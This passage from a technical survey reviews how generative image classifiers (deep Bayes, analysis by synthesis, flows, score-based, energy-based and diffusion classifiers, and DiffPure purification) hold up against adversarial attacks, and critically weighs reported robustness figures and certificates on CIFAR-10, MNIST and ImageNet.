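For the ten-class problem, the researchers combined deep Bayes with VGG16, an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. The VAE modelled the distribution of VGG16's internal features instead of pixels, which raised accuracy on unattacked images to about 90%. Under white-box attack, the combination did much better than VGG16 alone.

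### How deep Bayes failed

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences, including Deep Bayes. The original Deep Bayes results already contained a warning sign, because accuracy on MNIST had not fallen to zero at a budget of 0.5. The score is difficult to attack as a whole because it has four terms, random draws and a mixture of exponentials and logarithms, so Tramèr and colleagues looked for a part that mattered more than the rest.

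They first tried random perturbations. Random noise is normally a weak attack, but a few thousand attempts per image reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 50%. The attack worked because the score varied from run to run. Classifying the same unmodified digit repeatedly gave a wrong label 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image again and again. Drawing more latent vectors would reduce the variance but make classification slower.

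Tramèr and colleagues wanted perturbations that would fool the classifier reliably rather than by chance. When they compared the four terms across classes, only the label's cross-entropy differed much. They ran PGD on this term alone, using 100 latent vectors instead of ten to average out the randomness, then tested the altered images on the original classifier. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST (ε = 0.3) and the ten-class CIFAR-10 model (ε = 8/255). The KL-divergence detector, the strongest of the rejection tests, caught only 20% of the attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

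Minimising the KL divergence directly was slow and didn't work. For CIFAR-10, changing the input to the VAE was easier. The attack perturbed an image until its VGG16 features resembled those of an ordinary image from another class, so everything computed from the features looked normal too. It fooled the classifier and the detector at once on every image. On MNIST, each adversarial example succeeded in about 90% of runs. The other runs failed because of randomness in the score, since the attack succeeded every time when the random draws were fixed.

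Modelling the images may have given so little protection because the label term dominated the decision. That term comes from a decoder that predicts the label from the latent vector, much as a discriminative classifier would. The reconstruction error, which should measure how well the image fits a class, was nearly the same for all classes and so had little influence. The earlier check for masking could not reveal this, because the white-box and query-based attacks both targeted the same noisy combined score. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the airplane and frog models, so the figures for those models still come from the original, weaker attacks.

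### Analysis by synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, had built a generative classifier in which reconstruction does decide the label. Their method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), trains a separate VAE for each digit. It uses the encoders only in training, because an encoder is itself a network that an attacker can fool. To classify an image, the program searches each digit's latent space for the vector that best reproduces it. The search tries 8,000 random vectors and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. The score for class y is

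max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ],

where G_y(z) is the decoder's image and the penalty is larger for unusual latent vectors.

A score based on distance cannot change abruptly. Suppose the best reconstruction from the correct class is at distance r from the image, and the nearest image that another class can produce is at distance d. An ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can increase the first distance to at most r + ε and reduce the second to no less than d − ε. If the penalties are ignored, the label stays the same as long as

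ε < (d − r) / 2.

Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed radius of 0.69 on MNIST with the penalties included, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method. The guarantee depends on the search finding the best latent vector. They did not prove that it does, but considered it likely because the latent space is smooth and has few dimensions, and the search samples many random vectors.

They then tried many attacks on ABS, including some that estimate gradients and some that use only the predicted label. They also wrote an attack specifically for ABS that moves the image in small steps towards the best reconstruction from a wrong class. An image counted as robust only if every attack failed. Binary ABS, a variant, first rounds each pixel to black or white.

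| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, ε = 1.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Network of Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS was far more robust to ℓ2 attacks than the adversarially trained network. The perturbations that did fool it often produced digits halfway between two classes, as one would hope from a classifier that compares shapes. However, its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack was only 8%. The guarantee is in terms of Euclidean distance, and changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 norm of 8.4, far above 1.5.

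Binary ABS did much better under ℓ∞ attack, at 77%, but an ordinary network reached 64% with rounding alone, so much of that 77% may come from the rounding. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that rounding works only for greyscale images.

Later work gives reasons to doubt the figures for ABS but no direct replacement for them. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) copies them from the original paper and treats them as upper bounds. In *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) developed a stronger attack on classifiers that search for a latent vector. These classifiers are hard to attack because the best vector z* depends on the image through hundreds of search steps, and backpropagating through all of them is slow and makes the gradient vanish. The attack runs the search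 to the end, moves z* back by five steps, and runs the search forward again from there. Backpropagating through only this short second run approximates how z* would respond to a change in the image.

Chen and colleagues report that this attack breaks ABS more effectively than earlier attacks, including the one that Schott and colleagues designed for it. They mainly tested two-class tasks, such as telling 3 from 5, so their results do not show how far the 80% for ten digits would fall. They also found "holes" in the latent spaces of such defences, which are latent vectors that the decoder turns into images unlike the training data, or even into images of a class absent from that data. These holes can let the model for a wrong class reproduce an altered image better than it should.

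The method also scaled poorly. It needs one VAE per class and a separate search in each VAE for every image it classifies. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, Schott and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of only 54%.

### Flows, and how little a label is worth

VAEs only give a bound on the density, so poor density estimates might explain these failures. Fetaya and his co-authors tested this with flows, which compute the density exactly. A flow transforms the image through a series of reversible steps into a vector z of the same size, with a simple distribution. In their classifier, each class has its own normal distribution for z, and

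log p(x|y) = log p(z|y) + log |det J|.

The last term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or compresses space around x.

Their flow had a clean accuracy of 56.8% on CIFAR-10 when trained only to maximise this likelihood. A model can do very well on this objective while nearly ignoring the classes, because knowing which of the ten classes an image belongs to saves at most log₂ 10, or 3.3, of the roughly 10,000 bits needed to encode it. Giving classification more weight in the objective raised accuracy to 83.2%, and a change to the distribution of z raised it to 84.0%, both with slightly worse likelihoods.

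The same mismatch of scale undermines rejection. A ten-class model can be 99.999% confident when the correct class leads the others by only about 14 in log-likelihood, but the log-likelihoods run to thousands and vary widely between images. Fetaya and colleagues found that even for an accurate classifier, an image's likelihood under the wrong class looked about as normal as under the right one. In the invented data, the strong coordinate's evidence was likewise too small to stand out in the total.

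They adapted the boundary attack, which uses only the model's decisions, to attack the classifier and a likelihood threshold together. It starts from a genuine image of the wrong class and moves towards the image under attack, keeping the wrong label and staying above the threshold. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on every image with changes of at most 0.13 in ℓ2 distance, about a quarter of the usual budget. On MNIST, it never succeeded within a distance of 1.5. A gradient-based attack adapted to the same threshold succeeded on only 3% to 6% of the CIFAR-10 images, so an evaluation using only that attack would have missed the problem.

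A test without any attack helped to explain the difference. Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions and computed each blend's likelihood. On MNIST, the blends were much less likely than real digits, and every blend passed the threshold for only 0.5% of the pairs. On CIFAR-10, all the blends passed, compared with 78.6% of real test images. The boundary attack could therefore move a CIFAR-10 image from one class to another without entering a region where the model assigned low likelihood.

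They then placed MNIST digits on backgrounds cut from CIFAR-10 images. A conditional flow still labelled 98% of these pictures correctly, but the likelihoods it assigned to blends followed the same pattern as on CIFAR-10. This suggests that success on MNIST depends on its plain backgrounds, which leave the label to account for much of the variation between images. In photographs, most of the variation is unrelated to the label.

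### A nearly exact model can fail too

Fetaya and colleagues also proved that a model can be very close to the true distribution and still be easy to attack without detection. In their example, unlike in the invented data, the most accurate rule is robust to the attack and only the model's rule is fragile.

Class 0 has nearly all its points in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and a small share λ₁ inside the ball. Class 1 has nearly all its points far away, and a much smaller share λ₂ inside the ball. A point inside the ball therefore almost certainly belongs to class 0. The model matches the distribution of class 1 exactly, but for class 0 it spreads the density evenly over the ball and the shell.

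This error is tiny in high dimensions, where the shell contains nearly all the volume. With 3,072 dimensions and a shell 0.01 thick, the ball contains about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the total. If λ₁ is 0.001, the KL divergence between the true density of class 0 and the model's is only about 0.02. But if λ₂ is 0.000001, the model assigns class 1 a far higher probability than class 0 inside the ball.

An attacker can take a class-0 point from the shell, move it inwards by at most 0.01, and get the label "class 1". Class 0 makes up half the data, so almost half of all inputs are vulnerable. The overall density rises when the point enters the ball, so a test for improbable inputs cannot detect the move. The errors an attacker exploits can lie where natural data almost never fall, and the likelihood objective gives those regions almost no weight.

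### Score-based classifiers

A better generative model might still have helped in practice. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) used a diffusion model. Besides removing noise, such a model can define a smooth, reversible path from an image to pure noise. The log-density of the image is the log-density of the noise at the end of the path plus a correction for how much the path stretches or compresses space, as in a flow. The classifier computes this log-density once for each label and chooses the label with the highest value.

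This classifier reached a clean accuracy of 95.04% on CIFAR-10, close to the 95.42% of a comparable discriminative network. It also modelled the images better than earlier generative classifiers, at 3.11 bits per colour value compared with 3.53 for the flow. It gave blends of two images lower likelihoods than real ones, so it did not have the fault that Fetaya and colleagues had found.

Zimmermann and colleagues then attacked it with PGD, computing gradients through the whole path. One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a graphics processor, so they used only 216 images. Accuracy was 0% under both ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 and ℓ2 attacks of 0.5. The sample is small, but failing on every image in it is enough to show that the classifier is vulnerable to these attacks.

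The result shows that neither high likelihoods for blended images nor poor accuracy on clean images is the sole cause of the vulnerability. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that ABS benefited because Euclidean distance is a useful measure of similarity between digits, but not between photographs. They also cite Chen and colleagues' hypothesis that a robust generative classifier needs a latent space with few dimensions. In flows and score-based models, the latent vector has as many dimensions as the image. These experiments don't directly support either explanation.

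The classifier was also only slightly better than the discriminative network at handling ordinary image corruptions. Its accuracy averaged 76.2% over all the corruptions tested, compared with 74.4% for the discriminative network, but with the noise corruptions excluded it fell behind, at 75.7% to 80.2%. Its advantage was limited to noise, which the model had learned to remove. Later diffusion classifiers calculate their scores differently, so they need separate tests.

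### Energy-based models and a return to adversarial training

A discriminative network can also serve as a generative one without a change of structure. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, reinterpret the network's class scores s_y(x) as a joint density of images and labels:

p(x, y) = exp(s_y(x)) / Z, and therefore p(x) = Σ_y exp(s_y(x)) / Z.

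The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the first formula by the second gives the usual label probabilities, so the network classifies as before. Adding the same amount to all the scores of an image leaves those probabilities unchanged but changes p(x). Ordinary training therefore does not constrain p(x), so the new objective can train it to model the images as well.

Z is an integral over all possible images, which nobody can compute for a large network. Training avoids computing it by raising the density of real images and lowering the density of images sampled from the model. The resulting joint energy-based model had a clean accuracy of 92.9% on CIFAR-10. Grathwohl and colleagues report that it was also more robust than an ordinary classifier. Their work predates AutoAttack and the thirteen attacks of 2020, so the robustness claim needs the same caution as the early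 claims for deep Bayes.

*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) combines adversarial training with the joint energy-based objective, and finds that the combination models the distribution of images better than either method alone. This result does not show that modeling the distribution makes the classifier more robust.

Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, compared the two kinds of classifier more directly. He used adversarial training to learn a density model for each class, without computing its normalising constant, and then classified images using Bayes' rule. With models of similar capacity, the generative classifier performed about as well as an adversarially trained discriminative one on clean images and under perturbations of limited size. It did much better when the perturbations were larger than those used in training.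 Yin considers the approach most suitable for problems with few classes.

The advantage at larger budgets still needs to be confirmed with an adaptive attack, especially since an earlier defence by Yin and co-authors was among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Both classifiers had trained on attacked images, and at smaller budgets, modelling the distribution of each class added little to the robustness that this training provided.

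## Diffusion models used as classifiers

The score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues estimated densities by following each image along a path to pure noise, and it failed on every image they attacked. A diffusion model can also judge how well an image fits a class by how accurately it removes noise from that image. Classifiers that use this second method have done much better under attack. One of them, which was never trained on attacked images, has a reported robust accuracy of 75.67% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.71% for the best adversarially trained network.

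### How denoising error measures likelihood

To train a diffusion model, a program picks a training image x and a noise level t, draws a list n of normally distributed random numbers (one per colour value), and mixes the two:

xₜ = √αₜ · x + σₜ · n.

At the lowest noise level, αₜ is close to 1 and σₜ is close to 0, so the mixture looks like the original photograph. At the highest level, almost nothing of the photograph is left. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and, in a class-conditional model, the label y. It returns a guess n̂ at the noise, and training minimises the average of

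‖n̂(xₜ, t, y) − n‖².

This objective involves no attacker and doesn't reward correct labels. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little of it at a time, often in 1,000 steps.

The model's density for an image, p(x|y), adds up all the ways in which this process could end in x. There are far too many to compute, but a lower bound is within reach. Let q be the process that adds noise to x step by step. Then

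log p(x|y) = log E[ p(path|y) / q(path|x) ] ≥ E[ log( p(path|y) / q(path|x) ) ],

where E averages over noisy paths drawn from q. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms.

The right-hand side splits into one main term per denoising step. Each is minus the KL divergence between two normal distributions, one for the correct step back towards x and one for the step the model takes. If the two have the same spread, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. The centres differ only because one depends on the true noise n and the other on the guess n̂, so

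log p(x|y) ≥ C − E[ wₜ · ‖n̂(xₜ, t, y) − n‖² ].

Here C is a constant small enough to ignore, and wₜ sets how much each noise level counts. Because of this bound, a low denoising error guarantees a high density. Developers often set every wₜ to 1, which improves the generated pictures but no longer gives exactly this bound.

### From errors to a label

The classifier computes this bound for every class:

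1. Mix the image with random noise at each of many noise levels.
2. For each candidate label, give the network the noisy images and that label, and compare its guesses with the noise from step 1.
3. Average the squared errors for each label over all the noise levels.
4. Return the label with the lowest average.

The correct label should make denoising easier. When noise hides most of a truck, a network that receives the label "truck" can restore the wheels better than one that receives the label "frog". If all classes are equally common and e_y is the average weighted error for label y, Bayes' rule gives

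p(y|x) = exp(−e_y) / Σ_c exp(−e_c).

The formula uses the bound in place of the log-density. If the bound is looser for one class than for another, the classifier can rank the two classes wrongly even when the underlying density model is good.

### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) first tested this plain diffusion classifier. The classifier labelled 93.55% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 35.94% under ℓ∞ attack at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

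To find out what was going wrong, Chen, Dong and colleagues worked out how a perfect denoiser would behave on a finite collection of images. The resulting classifier picks the class whose stored images lie closest to the input, and it kept 100% accuracy under AutoAttack. It could hardly fail, because the collection included the test images, and a picture shifted by at most 8/255 per colour value almost always stays closer to its own original than to any other picture. The researchers take the result as support for their hypothesis that accurate density estimates lead to robust classification. But a perfect model of the underlying distribution, which has not stored the test images, can still be fragile, as the invented data with 3,000 weak coordinates showed.

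On attacked images, the real model's denoising error was much larger than the perfect model's. Chen, Dong and colleagues therefore added a step, called likelihood maximisation, that adjusts the input to lower this error before classifying it. Ideally the step would lower the error for the correct label. Since the program doesn't know that label, it uses the model without one:

minimise over x̂ the average of wₜ · ‖n̂(x̂ₜ, t) − n‖², subject to ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

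The program takes five gradient steps, each using one random noise level and one draw of noise, and keeps x̂ within the limit. This is much like PGD run on behalf of the defender. It is also a form of purification, though here a generative classifier labels the result. In a test on 100 images, robust accuracy rose and then fell as the limit grew, because with a large limit the steps can move an image into another class.

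The plain classifier runs the network once per class at every noise level. To save time, Chen, Dong and colleagues changed the network's last layer so that a single run returns predictions for all ten classes. They call the complete design the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). The table compares it with its two components and with two adversarially trained networks. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

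| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Spatial attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% | 0.01 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% | 0.01 |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% | 9.76 |
| Likelihood step and ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% | 0.10 |
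| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% | 1.43 |

RDC scored 4.77 points higher under ℓ∞ attack than the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and came within three points of the network trained against ℓ2 attacks under ℓ2 attack. A slower version without the shared last layer scored 80.07% under ℓ∞ attack but took 9.86 seconds per image.

The advantage also appeared in smaller tests on other image collections. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, RDC's robust accuracy was 53.12%, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network. On 256 ImageNet pictures sorted into nine broad classes, with a budget of 4/255, the figures were 58.40% and 56.64%, a difference of only four or five images.

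### How far to trust the 75.67%

Chen, Dong and colleagues used 512 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images, because running AutoAttack on all 10,000 would have taken too long. At this sample size, RDC's score of 75.67% has a margin of error of about 3.7 points either way. Its lead of 4.77 points over the adversarially trained network amounts to about 24 images. The sample does not seem unusually easy, since that network scored 70.90% on it and 70.69% on the full test set. But the later record of 73.71% is two points below RDC's score, well within the margin of error.

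A bigger concern is that the 75.67% comes from an attack that used approximate gradients. The likelihood step already uses a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which took too much memory for five steps. Chen, Dong and colleagues instead used BPDA, computing gradients as if the step left the image unchanged.

They could compute exact gradients only for a version of RDC with a single likelihood step. Its accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under BPDA, a difference of two images, and they concluded that BPDA was good enough. This is useful evidence because the single step accounts for most of RDC's improvement over the plain classifier's 35.94%. But the last six points come from the four extra steps, where BPDA's approximation could be less accurate.

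*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the same approximation works well against simple filters, which hardly alter an unperturbed image, but much less well against diffusion-based purification, which alters it more. The likelihood step is closer to a simple filter in this respect, since it can change each colour value by at most 8/255. However, a change of that size can cancel the perturbation. The step's true slope would then be close to zero, while BPDA assumes it is 1.

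Randomness may have weakened the attack too. With the likelihood step in front of an ordinary network, accuracy under attack was 71.68% when each step used one random noise level, but only 2.34% when each step averaged over all of them. Chen, Dong and colleagues argue that the random choices make the classifier respond more smoothly to small changes. They deny that randomness merely obstructed the attack, because they averaged gradients over 100 runs to allow for it. Such a large drop is still reason for suspicion. In the complete classifier (without the shared last layer), however, the same change lowered accuracy only from 80.07% to 73.24%. Gradients from separate runs of the plain classifier and RDC also agreed closely, and averaging them over five or ten runs did not change RDC's accuracy on 64 images.

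In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) object to tests of this kind because averaging gradients over random runs can produce a poor direction of attack, and testing each image once understates the risk from an attacker who can submit it repeatedly. They studied purification, but RDC also makes random choices each time it classifies an image.

We learn little from two of the other attacks on RDC. In one, Chen, Dong and colleagues looked for adversarial images that already had a low denoising error, so that the likelihood step would not change them. Accuracy was 77.54%, higher than under the BPDA attack. In the other, they used an idea from Tramèr and colleagues and tried to match the class scores of an ordinary image from another class. This attack had no effect, since accuracy was 90.04%, slightly higher than on unmodified images.

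The results for the spatial attack also need checking. The attack did not lower the plain classifier's accuracy by even one point, whereas the ℓ∞ attack lowered it by 58. The classifier may be insensitive to moved pixels, or the attack may have failed to find the right direction. RDC leads the ℓ∞-trained network by 34.5 points on average across all three kinds of attack, but by only 8.5 points without the spatial attack.

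RDC makes random choices and runs an optimisation loop on every image, and RobustBench's original rules exclude classifiers that do either. It is also slow to test, because it takes 1.43 seconds to classify an image on one graphics processor. At that speed, Square Attack's 5,000 queries would take about two hours for each image that withstands the attack. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purification method, estimates that RDC needs several hundred times as much computation per image as that method.

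An independent attack on the complete classifier is hard to find, though one may exist. Published attacks on diffusion-based defences, such as *DiffBreak* (2024), have mostly targeted purification. Designs that need less compute would be easier to test thoroughly. *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) evaluates one on the full CIFAR-10 test set, using PGD and BPDA attacks that average over random runs.

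*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) describes a diffusion classifier with an even higher claimed accuracy. Its developers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0 to denoise attacked images given their correct labels, which reintroduces adversarial training. They report accuracies of 82.81% under ℓ∞ attack and 86.05% under ℓ2 attack, both with a budget of 0.05. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 permits perturbations up to 55 times as long as an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 does. The two scores are surprisingly close given this difference, which suggests that the ℓ∞ attack may not have worked properly.

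### Certified diffusion classifiers

A certificate would remove the doubt about stronger attacks, since it covers every perturbation within the budget. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) first proves one for the plain diffusion classifier. This classifier's scores are averages over many noisy copies of the image. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of these copies, but the new distribution largely overlaps the old one, so the averages can change only slightly. The proof uses this to limit how fast the class probabilities can change as the ℓ2 size of the perturbation grows.

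The certificate is weak because it assumes that the probabilities change at the maximum rate all the way from the original image to the perturbed one. It cannot guarantee a radius above 0.39, and in experiments it guaranteed an average radius of 0.156. Both are below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

Randomised smoothing gives better guarantees. It classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image and returns the label that wins the most votes. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the winner's share of the votes and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's, no perturbation shorter than

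R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and those two shares, R is 0.64. Because the shares come from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

The method works with any classifier, but the guarantees are useful only if the classifier is accurate on noisy images. The plain diffusion classifier is designed for unmodified images, so Chen, Dong and colleagues derived likelihood bounds for images that are already noisy. In their best version, the program denoises the noisy image once without a label. It then adds more noise, denoises again under each candidate label, and picks the label whose results best match the first result.

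On 512 CIFAR-10 images, this classifier had a clean accuracy of 91.2%. Its certified accuracy was 82.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. These figures are four to six points higher than the previous best method's, which also used a diffusion model but needed extra training images. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy was 38.2%, about the same as several earlier methods. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, certified accuracy was 38.3% at a radius of 0.5.

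These guarantees don't apply to the 75.67% result. They are for a different classifier, which votes over noisy copies of an image and has no likelihood step, and they cover only perturbations with a limited ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, and fewer than two in five images have a guarantee even at an ℓ2 norm of 1.0.

Certification also takes an enormous amount of computation. The most accurate version uses 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, so it runs the network 100 million times for each image. Chen, Dong and colleagues give a figure of one billion, ten times what their formula implies. They reduced the computation needed for the underlying classifier by using the same noisy image for every class, so that differences in error come from the label rather than from random differences in the noise. With this change, eight noise levels gave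 about the same accuracy as many more.

### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model avoids the repeated denoising, because it calculates a likelihood directly. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, used one that converts an image into 680 tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of visual patterns. The tokens form a series of maps r₁ to r_K, from coarse to fine, and the model predicts each map from the coarser ones:

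p(x|y) = p(r₁|y) · p(r₂|r₁, y) · … · p(r_K|r₁, …, r_K₋₁, y).

The program runs the model once per class to compute this product. To save more time, it first compares the classes on the five coarsest maps, which contain only 55 tokens, and continues with the most promising classes. On a version of ImageNet with a hundred classes, the classifier came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy and used 89 times less computation.

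Chen, Inouye and Gao mainly studied accuracy, compute and behaviour on unusual images, where they did not find the robustness that others had reported for diffusion classifiers. They did not set out to build a defence against attackers, and one of their observations suggests that their classifier might make a poor one. When they added a little noise to the image's internal representation, the decoded picture looked almost the same, but 69% of its tokens changed and the estimated likelihood changed noticeably. Adding up the likelihoods of several noisy versions improved accuracy on clean images, but an attacker would look for changes that do more harm than random noise. Choosing a token from a list, like rounding, also has no useful gradient, so a failed PGD attack on this classifier would be weak evidence that it is robust. A proper test would need BPDA or a query-based attack, and the classifier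 uses little enough compute per image to make either practical.

### Diffusion models as a starting point for training

A diffusion model can also supply features for an ordinary discriminative classifier. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) took a diffusion model trained without labels and kept its weights fixed. They added noise to each image, ran the network once, and recorded the values inside one of its blocks. They then trained a small classifier, called a head, on those values, using no attacked images. The head was either a single linear layer or an attention layer, which can weigh different parts of its input against each other.

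They attacked the CIFAR-10 versions with the one-step gradient-sign attack, several iterative gradient attacks including PGD, an attack that minimises the perturbation, and AutoAttack. They also used two of AutoAttack's components separately, including APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives results for four heads. A higher noise step means more added noise.

| Head | Noise step | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
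|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 81% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 4% |
| Linear | 30 | 77% | 49.2% | 40.9% | 5% |
| Attention | 50 | 81% | 34.1% | 33.4% | 46% |
| Attention | 90 | 73% | 39.4% | 44.4% | 56% |

The 56% in the last row, which Yagoda and colleagues highlight, cannot be a worst-case figure. AutoAttack includes APGD, so with the same images and budget, accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than the 44.4% under APGD. The noise the classifier adds may have differed between runs, or the tests may have used different images or settings. This head's lowest score under any attack was 36.9%, so its robust accuracy is at most that. The linear heads are clearly not robust, since AutoAttack reduced both to 5% or less.

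The paper does not state the perturbation budget, so its figures are hard to compare with those for other defences. Yagoda and colleagues accept that their classifiers are less robust than the best adversarially trained networks, and recommend the method mainly because it takes little compute. Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own linear classifier built on diffusion features.

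### What learning to denoise contributes

The score-based classifier and the plain diffusion classifier both use diffusion models trained without attacks, and their clean accuracies are within two percentage points of each other. But ℓ∞ attacks reduced the score-based classifier's accuracy to 0% and the diffusion classifier's to 35.94%, so the way the program computes its scores seems to matter. The diffusion classifier averages over noisy copies of the image, and this averaging makes the certificate possible.

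An experiment with the shared last layer suggests that averaging alone isn't enough. Chen, Dong and colleagues trained that network with cross-entropy to classify images instead of removing noise from them. It labelled 82.48% of the test images correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0%, and pictures generated with it looked like noise. For the final RDC, they instead trained the network to copy the predictions of an ordinary diffusion model.

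Chen, Dong and colleagues suggest that a network must find robust features to remove noise but can classify without them. Another possible reason is that the certificate's proof assumes the denoised images stay within the normal range of colours, and training with cross-entropy does not keep them there. The experiment was a by-product of their attempt to make the classifier faster, and the network was also much less accurate on unmodified images, so it is not a careful comparison of two objectives. But the network had the same structure under both objectives, which makes this fairly direct evidence that the choice of objective affects robustness.

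The 35.94% is a better guide than the 75.67% to what denoising alone achieves, because the attack could compute the plain classifier's gradient from end to end. That accuracy is about half that of the adversarially trained network on the same images. Whether the likelihood step doubles it depends on how accurate RDC remains under an attack that uses exact gradients through all five steps. The memory of a single graphics processor limited the exact attack that Chen, Dong and colleagues ran, so an attacker with larger machines could settle the question.

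## Diffusion models used to clean images before classification

The likelihood step in the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) cleans an image before a diffusion model labels it. In most purification defences, an ordinary classifier labels the cleaned image. Developers can put the cleaning model in front of an existing classifier without retraining the classifier. Neither network has to train on attacked images, so the defence is not fitted to one kind of perturbation. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known design, DiffPure, and reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Later attacks reduced that figure to about 46%, and to less than 20% when the attacker could submit an image repeatedly or knew the cleaning model's random numbers in advance.

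### Drowning the perturbation in noise

DiffPure labels an image in three stages:

1. Mix the image with random noise, up to a chosen noise level t*.
2. Start the diffusion model's denoising process at that level, instead of at pure noise, and run it to the end. Each step removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mainly used t* = 0.1, or 100 of the usual 1,000 noise levels. With a standard noise schedule, and colour values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the mixture is about

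0.95 · (image + perturbation) + 0.32 · noise.

The noise typically shifts each colour value by about 41/255, five times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. But the noisy image still contains 95% of the perturbation. Defenders hope that a model trained to restore clean photographs will restore the truck but not the perturbation.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never increases the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images, so with enough noise the two become hard to tell apart. The noise also hides the photograph, however, and a model with too little left to work from may restore a convincing picture of another class. A second theorem limits how far the cleaned image can be from the original. With high probability,

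distance ≤ ‖δ‖ + A(t*) + B(t*),

where A and B are zero at t* = 0 and grow with the noise level. This bound describes only the cost of adding noise. It is smallest when there is no purification at all, so it does not show that the filter removes any of the perturbation.

The right amount of noise therefore has to be found by experiment. As t* increased in DiffPure's tests, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, repeated the experiment with a stronger attack and found that robust accuracy peaked at around 200 noise levels, twice DiffPure's setting.

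Earlier filters used variational autoencoders and other generative models. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a filter can search for the list whose image best matches the input. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues partly broke a GAN filter for digits, and an attack with BPDA reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% for PixelDefend, a filter built on an autoregressive model. Nie and colleagues also tested filters on a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, using BPDA and a budget of 16/255. Accuracy was 0% with a variational autoencoder and between 11% and 75% with GAN filters, depending on how they found the matching image. It was about 90% with DiffPure, but BPDA later proved to be a weak attack on diffusion models.

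### DiffPure under stronger attacks

An attacker needs the gradient through the whole filter, which runs a large network once per denoising step. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values of every run, which takes more memory than a graphics processor has. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and avoids this storage. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how closely a numerical solver retraces the denoising. They combined it with AutoAttack and averaged over 20 draws of the filter's full set of random numbers.

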